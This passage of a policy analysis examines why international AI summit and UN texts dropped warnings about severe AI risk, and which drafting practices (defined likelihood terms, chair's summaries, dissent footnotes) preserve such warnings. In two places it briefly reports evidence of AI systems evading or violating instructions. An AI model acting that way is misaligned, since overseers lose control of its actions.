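The host usually controls the first draft, and the tone of the summits changed with the host. Britain hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, and both summits addressed severe risks. India co-hosted Paris and then hosted New Delhi, where the declaration was mostly about sharing AI's benefits. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift "from 'AI safety' as the organizing frame" towards adoption and development. India opened the New Delhi summit to 300,000 people and presented its own use of AI in public services as a model.

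This explanation fits all four summits without assuming that anyone deleted a warning. But the first drafts are not public, so we cannot rule out that the host softened the text after hearing from other governments.

#### The change in American policy

The Trump administration took office in January 2025, between the Seoul and Paris summits. At Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". At New Delhi, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, totally rejected global governance of AI. But the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a week after voting against the UN panel, and Brookings suggests that the declaration's "voluntary" and "non-binding" language may explain the endorsement. The vote and the endorsement together suggest that Washington objects more to international institutions than to any particular sentence.

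At the summits, the effect of American policy cannot be separated from that of the host, because both changed at about the same time. The General Assembly's texts are better evidence. The 2024 resolution, which the United States sponsored under the previous administration, already lacked any mention of loss of control or catastrophe, and the Compact lost its early warnings that June. The change in American policy may have made later texts weaker, but it cannot have started the pattern.

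#### Developing countries' priorities

Many governments are more worried about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined what governments said at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, and found that access to the technology was the theme most likely to lead to commitments. Governments were divided on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention rights.

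The drafts show the same priority. The second revision of resolution 79/325 listed "capacity gaps" as one of the Dialogue's subjects. The third replaced those two words with a 41-word passage on access to AI, computing power and skills in developing countries, while the wording on safe systems stayed the same length. AEI, an American think tank, has questioned whether the panel and the Dialogue exist to support research on safety or to distribute AI's benefits.

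These priorities explain what negotiators added better than what they removed. A declaration can cover both access to AI and its dangers, and several developing countries had endorsed Bletchley's warning. The additions may have contributed to the removals by taking up negotiating time, since delegations that spend the last week on computing power have less time to defend a sentence about control.

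#### Honest uncertainty

Governments may have written less about catastrophe because they were unsure of it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says governments and companies disagree about both the risks of AI and the safeguards it needs. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN scientific panel described the evidence as rapidly changing and often conflicting.

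Uncertainty is a good explanation for the lack of numbers, since the panel gave no probability of catastrophe either, but it does not explain the decline after 2023 well. At Bletchley, governments admitted that they did not fully understand the models and warned about them anyway. By 2026 researchers had more evidence of systems evading instructions, but the word "risk" had disappeared. Governments that were honestly uncertain should have said what they were uncertain about. The panel similarly warned that governments may act too late if they wait for clear evidence.

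Of the four explanations, the host's agenda best accounts for whether a summit text mentions danger at all. Consensus seems to matter more at the UN, where it weakened governments' commitments on AI but left the general word "risks" in place.

### The charge of normative inflation

The opposite criticism is that governments have produced too many statements about AI. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), Floridi argues that each new declaration influences behaviour less if no institution enforces the earlier ones, just as each banknote is worth less when a central bank prints more money without more goods to buy. Researchers had already counted 84 documents of AI ethics principles by 2019.

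Floridi describes three ways this happens:

- Audiences stop paying attention when every summit is "historic".
- People lose trust in institutions whose declarations change nothing, and the distrust spreads to other institutions.
- Companies and governments learn that they can sign without changing what they do.

Experts become cynical as a result, while the general public may wrongly assume that someone is in charge.

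In the fable, the boy lies about the wolf, but Floridi writes that here the wolf "was always real" and the warning has no consequences. On this view, governments' texts exaggerate urgency and promises, but not the hazard. A text can therefore weaken its warning while making cooperation sound more important than it is.

The summit texts only partly fit this account. Floridi describes the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as each pledging historic cooperation on AI safety, but the leaked Paris draft barely mentioned risk and the New Delhi declaration did not mention it at all. So although the number of declarations has grown, governments were not repeating the same warning.

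The evidence of inflation is better in governments' statements about the technology's importance. Natorski finds that agreed texts present AI as opening a new and inevitable era. The Compact, for example, begins by claiming that digital technologies are "dramatically transforming our world". That sentence places no burden on any government, so the veto theory also predicts that it would survive.

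Floridi recommends fewer texts with more force behind them, not the removal of warnings, and suggests that rival powers could most easily reach narrow agreements on specific dangers such as catastrophic AI risks. Floridi also lists four signs that a declaration may lead to something binding: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding instrument, duties for identifiable actors, and monitoring or reporting. The New Delhi declaration has none of them. Resolution 79/325 has a review date and requires an annual report, though the report covers AI research rather than government action.

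Floridi acknowledges that the argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely, as non-binding data protection rules did before the EU's data protection law. Floridi thinks the conditions for that are mostly missing for AI at the international level, but does not measure whether the newer declarations have lost influence. Evidence that people ignore repeated warnings, such as studies of tornado alerts, may not apply to governments.

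Whether the warnings overstate the danger is a separate question, and the answer depends on which experts are chosen as the standard. The two main expert texts are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio helped lead both. If both overstated the danger, a balanced declaration would look diluted by comparison.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test these explanations by following individual risk statements through successive drafts and comparing each draft with what experts thought at the time. They would need four kinds of information.

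The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists the dated drafts of resolution 79/325 and the meetings between them, including five readings of the zero draft. A similar record for summit statements would require the hosts to release their first drafts.

The drafts do not show who asked for each change. According to a letter published by the United Nations (2025), the co-facilitators built the second revision from member states' edits and their own "bridging proposals". Researchers would need those edits, with dates, to check whether a sentence changed after a particular government objected to it.

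At least two people should score each sentence for how severe and likely the harm is, what causes it and who is responsible. They should see the sentences in random order, without knowing which draft or forum they came from or which government proposed a change. Otherwise, a scorer who expects consensus to weaken warnings may score the sentences to fit that expectation.

To set a benchmark, researchers should ask a wide range of experts, including sceptics, to score privately how strong a statement the evidence supported at the date of each draft. If they used a published expert report instead, the benchmark would include any caution or alarm its authors had negotiated.

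The explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Veto | Statements weaken after one or a few states object, and more often under consensus than in opt-in texts |
| Host's agenda | Warnings are missing from the first draft, and their strength changes with the host |
| American policy | Statements weaken after January 2025 in texts the United States helps to negotiate |
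| Developing countries' priorities | Risk statements shrink as those countries' proposals on access are added |
| Honest uncertainty | Wording weakens only where experts are also less confident |
| Inflated alarm | Wording is stronger than the experts' scores |

There are probably too few AI texts to show the effect of the decision rule on their own. Suppose governments weaken 40% of risk statements under consensus and 25% in opt-in texts, and researchers have 200 statements of each kind. If the statements were independent, the 15-point gap would be more than three times its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might move the result. But statements in the same text tend to be kept or weakened together. With 25 statements in each text and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the gap would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Researchers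 would need about 18 texts under each rule for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

Researchers would therefore have to include other subjects, such as food, climate and weapons, and compare statements about similar hazards. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that governments have created many bodies with varying structures to establish scientific consensus, so researchers would have many to compare. The study would still miss warnings that drafters left out because they expected an objection, unless the drafters agreed to interviews.

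Researchers could start a smaller test now, using the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold the consultations on "common understandings", and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they are already planning the months ahead. Researchers could publish a forecast before the first draft appears, then compare the result with the expert panel's July 2026 report. If the veto theory is right, governments will keep the word "risks" and leave out "catastrophic outcomes" and any duty to act on them.

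## Which drafting practices have kept the substance?

Negotiators at the second Global Dialogue will probably keep the word "risks" and drop most of the detail, but drafters in several bodies have kept more. Some of their practices make a warning harder to remove from the negotiated text. Others put it in a document that governments do not negotiate, where it stays intact but is easier to ignore.

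### Tying a finding to published research

A government finds it harder to dismiss a sentence as the opinion of a few authors when published studies support every part of it, because it must then dispute the studies in front of scientists who know them. IPCC authors relied on this in 2013 to keep the carbon budget in their summary. The carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit.

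The carbon budget depends on two effects that roughly cancel out. As carbon dioxide builds up, each extra tonne traps a little less heat, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of it. Each tonne therefore adds about the same warming whenever people emit it, and warming stops only when emissions fall to about zero. For governments, this implied leaving much of the world's coal, oil and gas in the ground and deciding who could use the rest of the budget.

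*Changing climate change* gives the fullest account of how the carbon budget entered the IPCC's work, drawing on drafts, meeting reports and interviews with the scientists. Several teams published estimates of the budget in 2008 and 2009. When some of them presented their work to climate negotiators in 2009, the negotiators said it would have to go through the IPCC before policymakers could really consider it. Some of these scientists then contributed to the chapter on long-term climate change in the IPCC's next report on physical science.

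The chapter's authors learned from comments on the drafts, and from rumours, that some governments disliked the idea, so they backed each sentence with many references. The summary that governments edited left out some of those references, but a delegation that challenged a line in it was also challenging the chapter it was based on.

Governments met to approve the summary in September 2013. Among other objections, critics of the carbon budget passage said that a figure showing warming against total carbon dioxide emissions ignored other greenhouse gases. Whenever a delegation asked for more information, colleagues elsewhere ran new calculations for the authors at the meeting. The talks went on into the early hours of the last day, with a press conference already scheduled. The objecting countries then gave in, and governments approved the carbon budget last, with some additions.

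The approved summary kept the finding's numbers. It put the limit on total emissions at about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon for a better than 66% chance of keeping warming from carbon dioxide alone below 2°C. Allowing for other greenhouse gases reduced that limit to about 790 billion tonnes, of which people had already emitted about 515 billion by 2011. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments adopted the aim of balancing emissions with removals in the second half of the century, which is consistent with a limit on total emissions.

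The passage survived partly because of its references, but also because the objectors faced a deadline and IPCC authors can in practice refuse changes to their findings. The account also relies heavily on interviews with scientists who wanted the passage to succeed. Still, the authors' preparation let them answer each objection before time ran out, which mattered because delay usually helps the side that wants less in a text.

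The practice caused a problem the following year, when the IPCC put a table of carbon budgets in its synthesis report. Some developing countries wanted to limit warming to 1.5°C and asked for matching budgets. Researchers had mostly studied 2°C, so the authors had to produce the 1.5°C figures specially, using models designed for higher temperatures. They included these weakly supported figures because they feared that those countries would otherwise oppose the whole table. The threat of a veto made the table more precise than the evidence justified.

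Governments also accepted a table row comparing the remaining carbon budget with the world's much larger fossil fuel reserves. This surprised the scientists, who speculated that Saudi Arabia and others had not been paying attention. So some of the content may have survived by luck.

Governments deleted emissions figures in Berlin in 2014 even though published research supported the figures. The governments disagreed about how to group countries, which more references could not settle. Relying on published research also works against warnings that are too new to have been studied much, such as the faster loss of ice that the IPCC left out of its sea-level range in 2007.

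### Defining the words for likelihood

Negotiators can argue for hours over "probably" and "possibly" because neither word has a fixed meaning. The IPCC gives its authors a scale that defines each term as a range of probabilities, and prints the definitions in a footnote to its summaries.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
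| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood scale ties each term to a range of probabilities, so readers can see how much a change of wording means. In 2001 governments approved a statement that greenhouse gases were "likely" (at least 66%) to have caused most of the recent warming. The term became "very likely" (at least 90%) in 2007, and in 2013 the panel called it "extremely likely" (at least 95%) that human influence was the main cause. By contrast, the joint WHO-China team that studied the origin of COVID-19 attached no probabilities to its phrases, so readers could not tell what probability it meant by "extremely unlikely".

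The drawback of defining probability terms is that readers often don't use the definitions. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give a number for each probability term. Their answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they could look the definitions up. The answers also varied widely from person to person, and people confused one term with another.

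Budescu's team repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014. In general, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors had intended. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70%, for example, sees a 30% chance that the statement is wrong, when the authors meant at most 10%. Similarly, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30%, instead of 10% or less, overestimates a small risk. Readers can therefore take a warning as weaker than intended even when negotiators leave its defined terms unchanged.

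The 2014 study also tested printing the range next to the words as a remedy, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This moved people's answers closer to the definitions and helped them distinguish between the terms. The pattern was similar across the countries and languages. A drafter could make this change with little effort, although it puts back the kind of number that governments may want to remove.

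Defined terms do not prevent governments from lowering the stated certainty, as they did with one finding on impacts in 2007. The ranges on the likelihood scale overlap, so something with a 95% probability is "very likely" but also "likely", which covers everything from 66% up. A government can therefore weaken a sentence by getting "very likely" changed to "likely" without making it false, even under a rule that the summary must be consistent with the report. Printing the authors' own range would prevent this.

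Experts also need some basis for choosing a term. Without one, they might omit a hazard or use only "may", which commits them only to the event being possible.

### Letting the chair decide

The chair of the International AI Safety Report decides how to settle disagreements. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first report. Each country at the Bletchley summit and the United Nations could nominate someone to an advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and the secretariat had to seek consensus among the panel's members and take their comments on drafts.

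The chair chose the writers, had the last word on scope and wording, and made the final decision when members could not agree. Members then saw a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee could therefore criticise a sentence but not remove it. The report was to make no policy recommendations, which left governments with less to object to.

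The second edition covered loss of control over AI in the same month that governments left the subject out of the New Delhi declaration, which suggests that the design can keep a contested risk in a text. The evidence is indirect, because the drafts are not public and nobody can check whether any nominee tried to remove the passage. The 2024 rules also applied only to the first report, and the UK government planned to review them before any others.

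The drawback is that the report depends on one person. If the chair overstates or understates a danger, the advisers can record their disagreement but cannot correct the text. Bengio has strong public views on AI risk, so a sceptical government can say that the report reflects his opinion. Footnotes help answer that charge only if members use them to explain what they dispute and why.

The design does not ensure that governments use the findings afterwards. They commissioned the report to inform the summits, but at New Delhi they did not repeat any of its findings on severe risks. Because they had not agreed to its text, they did not have to explain the omission.

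### Making experts answer for their own text

No one on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the final say. According to the disclaimer in its July report, the panel itself is responsible for the report's content and publication, and exercised "full discretion" over what to include. The text reflects a "broad consensus" of the 40 members, so each of them can sign the report while disagreeing with parts of it.

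A panel that required full agreement would lose many sentences. In the earlier model, if 40 people each had a 1% chance of objecting to any given sentence, about a third of the sentences would be cut. The July report contains several sentences that a single determined member could have removed under that rule, including one stating that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

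As with the International AI Safety Report, the drafts are not public, so it is unclear whether any member objected to these sentences. The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new diseases provides better evidence for the practice. It published its findings in 2025 even though four of its members refused to be listed as authors.

The drawback is that readers cannot see where the members disagreed. The panel did not publish what share of its members counts as "broad", and the disclaimer does not identify the disputed points, so a sentence that 39 members support looks the same as one that 25 support.

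#### Criticism of the panel's independence

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden raised this problem within days of the report's release. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had presented a "smoothed" consensus, although the General Assembly had told it to document scientific disagreement. They wanted the panel to set out competing views with the evidence for each and to use calibrated terms for confidence, as the IPCC does.

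They misquoted the disclaimer, though, writing that "no member endorses every point". It says that no member "is expected to" do so, so most members may have agreed with everything. The report also includes conflicting evidence on some subjects, such as jobs. But the criticism holds for the warning about catastrophe, which has no defined likelihood term and no account of how far members disagreed.

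Their main complaint was about independence. Governments appoint the members from a list drawn up by the UN Secretary-General, and the panel times its reports to suit the Dialogue. Its secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policy mandate. The report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't give the amounts or conditions of their funding. It also doesn't include declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee that reviews them in confidence.

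The researchers also faulted the panel for taking many of its figures on AI's abilities from AI companies or groups close to them, even though it criticised those companies for testing their own models. They questioned why the panel gave so much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, which some of its best-known members study, and less to the harm that existing systems do.

The five stressed that none of this was evidence that a government or company had captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. Most of their proposals would take little to adopt, and some would protect the panel's warnings by making it harder for a government that dislikes a finding to dismiss it as the work of interested parties.

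The design's other weakness is that it gives governments no part in the result. Finlay (2026) made this point in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, written with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, after the two had led the Geneva Dialogue's theme on safe AI. They wrote that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them have "no structured way to talk to one another", and wanted a formal channel from the panel to the negotiators before the next Dialogue in May 2027.

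### Dissenting footnotes and a two-thirds rule

Before governments settled the design of the UN's scientific panel on AI, three researchers linked to the University of Oxford proposed a way to involve governments without giving each one a veto. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, should review an annual report written by independent experts.

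Each sentence of the experts' text would stand unless a two-thirds majority voted to change it, though a state that disagreed could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus and, if that failed, could approve it by a two-thirds majority. The expert committee would agree on the annual report by consensus but include every credible position on a disputed point. Councils representing industry and civil society could also add footnotes if their members were unanimous.

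With 40 states on the council, 27 would have to support a change. Suppose each state has a 30% chance of wanting to weaken a particular sentence, independently of the others. At least one state will almost certainly want to, and under consensus one is enough to block the original wording. The chance that 27 or more will want to is about one in a million. Real states do not decide independently, so the true chance would be higher, but a small group could no longer delete a sentence.

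No UN body has used this exact combination for a scientific report, so there is no case of it preserving a warning. The nearest precedents are encouraging. In 2007, Austria and Tuvalu used IPCC footnotes to record their disagreement without changing the sentences they disputed. Accident investigators also append states' objections to their reports. The proposal compares its footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty while rejecting part of it.

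The drawback is that the same two-thirds rule that protects a sentence would let 14 states block the whole report. If each state again has a 30% chance of objecting to the sentence, there is about a 30% chance that at least 14 will object. Most would not reject an entire report over one sentence, but they could threaten to, and the experts might give way. The council would also approve the list of experts, so governments would have some influence over the text before anyone writes it.

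Morse and colleagues recommended that each working group release its own report as a preliminary draft as soon as its members approved it. Governments would then negotiate over findings that were already public, and readers could see what had changed.

The three researchers accepted the risk of government influence because they expected a state-approved report to attract more attention and have more effect on policy. The Umeå researchers wanted the panel to be more insulated from states. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel whose reports do not need government approval. The three researchers' proposal therefore failed to persuade the negotiators, although nothing suggests that the negotiators rejected the footnotes in particular.

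### The chair's summary

Because no government has to agree to a chair's summary, the chair can in principle include a warning that one of them would have blocked. The first AI safety summit produced such summaries alongside the Bletchley declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains summaries by the chairs of several roundtables, including ones on the misuse of advanced AI and on loss of control. Britain published them as chair of the summit and noted that they were not government policy. The UK government also issued a separate chair's statement, which launched what became the International AI Safety Report. But the declaration also warned of misuse and loss of control, so these documents do not show that a chair's summary can preserve a warning that governments would have removed.

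The Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva is a better test, because the only form of outcome agreed for it was a chair's summary. Delegations from 163 countries attended on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The scientific panel presented its report on the first day. According to a United Nations transcript of one session, the discussions were meant to give the co-chairs insights and possible priority actions to consider in their summary.

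The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published 18 pages on 8 September. They listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development but has wide social, economic and other implications, so governments should weigh its opportunities against its risks and build countries' capacity to use it.
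- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments must consider human rights throughout AI's life cycle, and in particular protect children from harm.
- Governing AI takes cooperation between countries and with companies and other groups, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

The word "risks" appears once in this list, without an example. The only specific warning, about harm to children, does not describe the harm. None of the four areas mentions loss of control, cyberattacks or the catastrophic outcomes the scientific panel warned about during the same meeting.

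Civil society groups wanted the summary to include "red lines", such as bans on mass biometric surveillance, manipulative AI and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to use, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*. None of these is among the summary's four areas of convergence. Two weeks after the summary came out, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora called for independent tests before companies release new AI systems, for published safety protocols and for incident monitoring. Those demands are not in the four areas either, although the two had led the discussion on safety.

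The co-chairs may simply have reported the meeting accurately. According to EJIL: Talk!, governments said very little in Geneva about where to prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. The co-chairs also acknowledged that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

But a chair who lists only points of convergence restores much of the veto's effect. A hazard that some delegations stress and others dispute gets left out, however strong the evidence for it. The co-chairs were free to write what they liked, but they also had reason to be cautious, since they had worked to keep every member state on board and the process depends on governments' continued support.

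A chair can avoid this by also reporting what was disputed. A sentence such as "Many delegations warned of loss of control, while others thought the evidence too weak" would keep the warning and describe the meeting fairly. But governments can ignore it, and because they never accepted the wording, drafters of a later text cannot treat it as agreed language.

### How the practices compare

A warning in a negotiated text is more useful than one in an independent report to people who want to hold governments to it. Campaigners have quoted approved IPCC summaries in court, and negotiators can copy adopted wording into later texts. A government cannot easily disown words it let through, although four governments refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report in Katowice in 2018. A warning in an independent report is usually stronger and more exact, but a government that dislikes it can ignore it.

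Drafters can put a finding both in a chapter that governments do not edit and in a summary that they approve. The carbon budget appeared in both, and the chapter made the summary easier to defend. The UN's arrangements for AI include a strong expert report and a forum where governments talk, but nothing yet brings the report's findings to the forum.

The table ranks the practices by how strong the evidence is that they keep a finding's substance, strongest first. A low rank may mean only that few bodies have tried the practice. The ranking gives more weight to recorded votes and published objections than to comparisons between different documents, because votes and objections show what opponents wanted and failed to get.

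| Practice | Evidence | Strength | Where the finding ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback vote | Codex adopted experts' limits unchanged after consensus failed, in 2012 and 2023, though these were statements of safety | Strong | Negotiated text |
| Objections appended to an accident report | The Dutch finding on flight MH17 stood despite Russia's objections; Ethiopia did not append American comments properly | Fairly strong | Investigators' report |
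| Official who decides after advice | The WHO declared an mpox emergency in 2022 although its committee was divided | Moderate; one clear case | Official declaration, not negotiated |
| Authors' say over changes | IPCC authors routinely block wording that contradicts their report, but could not prevent the deletions of 2014 | Moderate | Negotiated text |
| Published research behind each sentence | The carbon budget survived in 2013; the emissions figures did not in 2014 | Moderate; one detailed case | Negotiated text |
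| Defined likelihood terms | Good experiments on how people read them; little evidence that they stop governments from weakening a finding | Moderate for readers, weak for negotiations | Negotiated text |
| Experts answer for their own text | The WHO's origins group published despite four dissenters; the UN's AI panel issued a warning that governments had not | Limited | Separate report |
| Chair decides, with dissent noted | The International AI Safety Report covers loss of control; no public drafts | Limited | Separate report |
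| Chair's summary | In Geneva the areas of convergence left out the expert panel's main warnings | Weak; the best test went against it | Separate document |
| Dissenting footnotes with two-thirds approval | Untried as a whole; similar footnotes have worked at the IPCC | None yet | Text that states approve |
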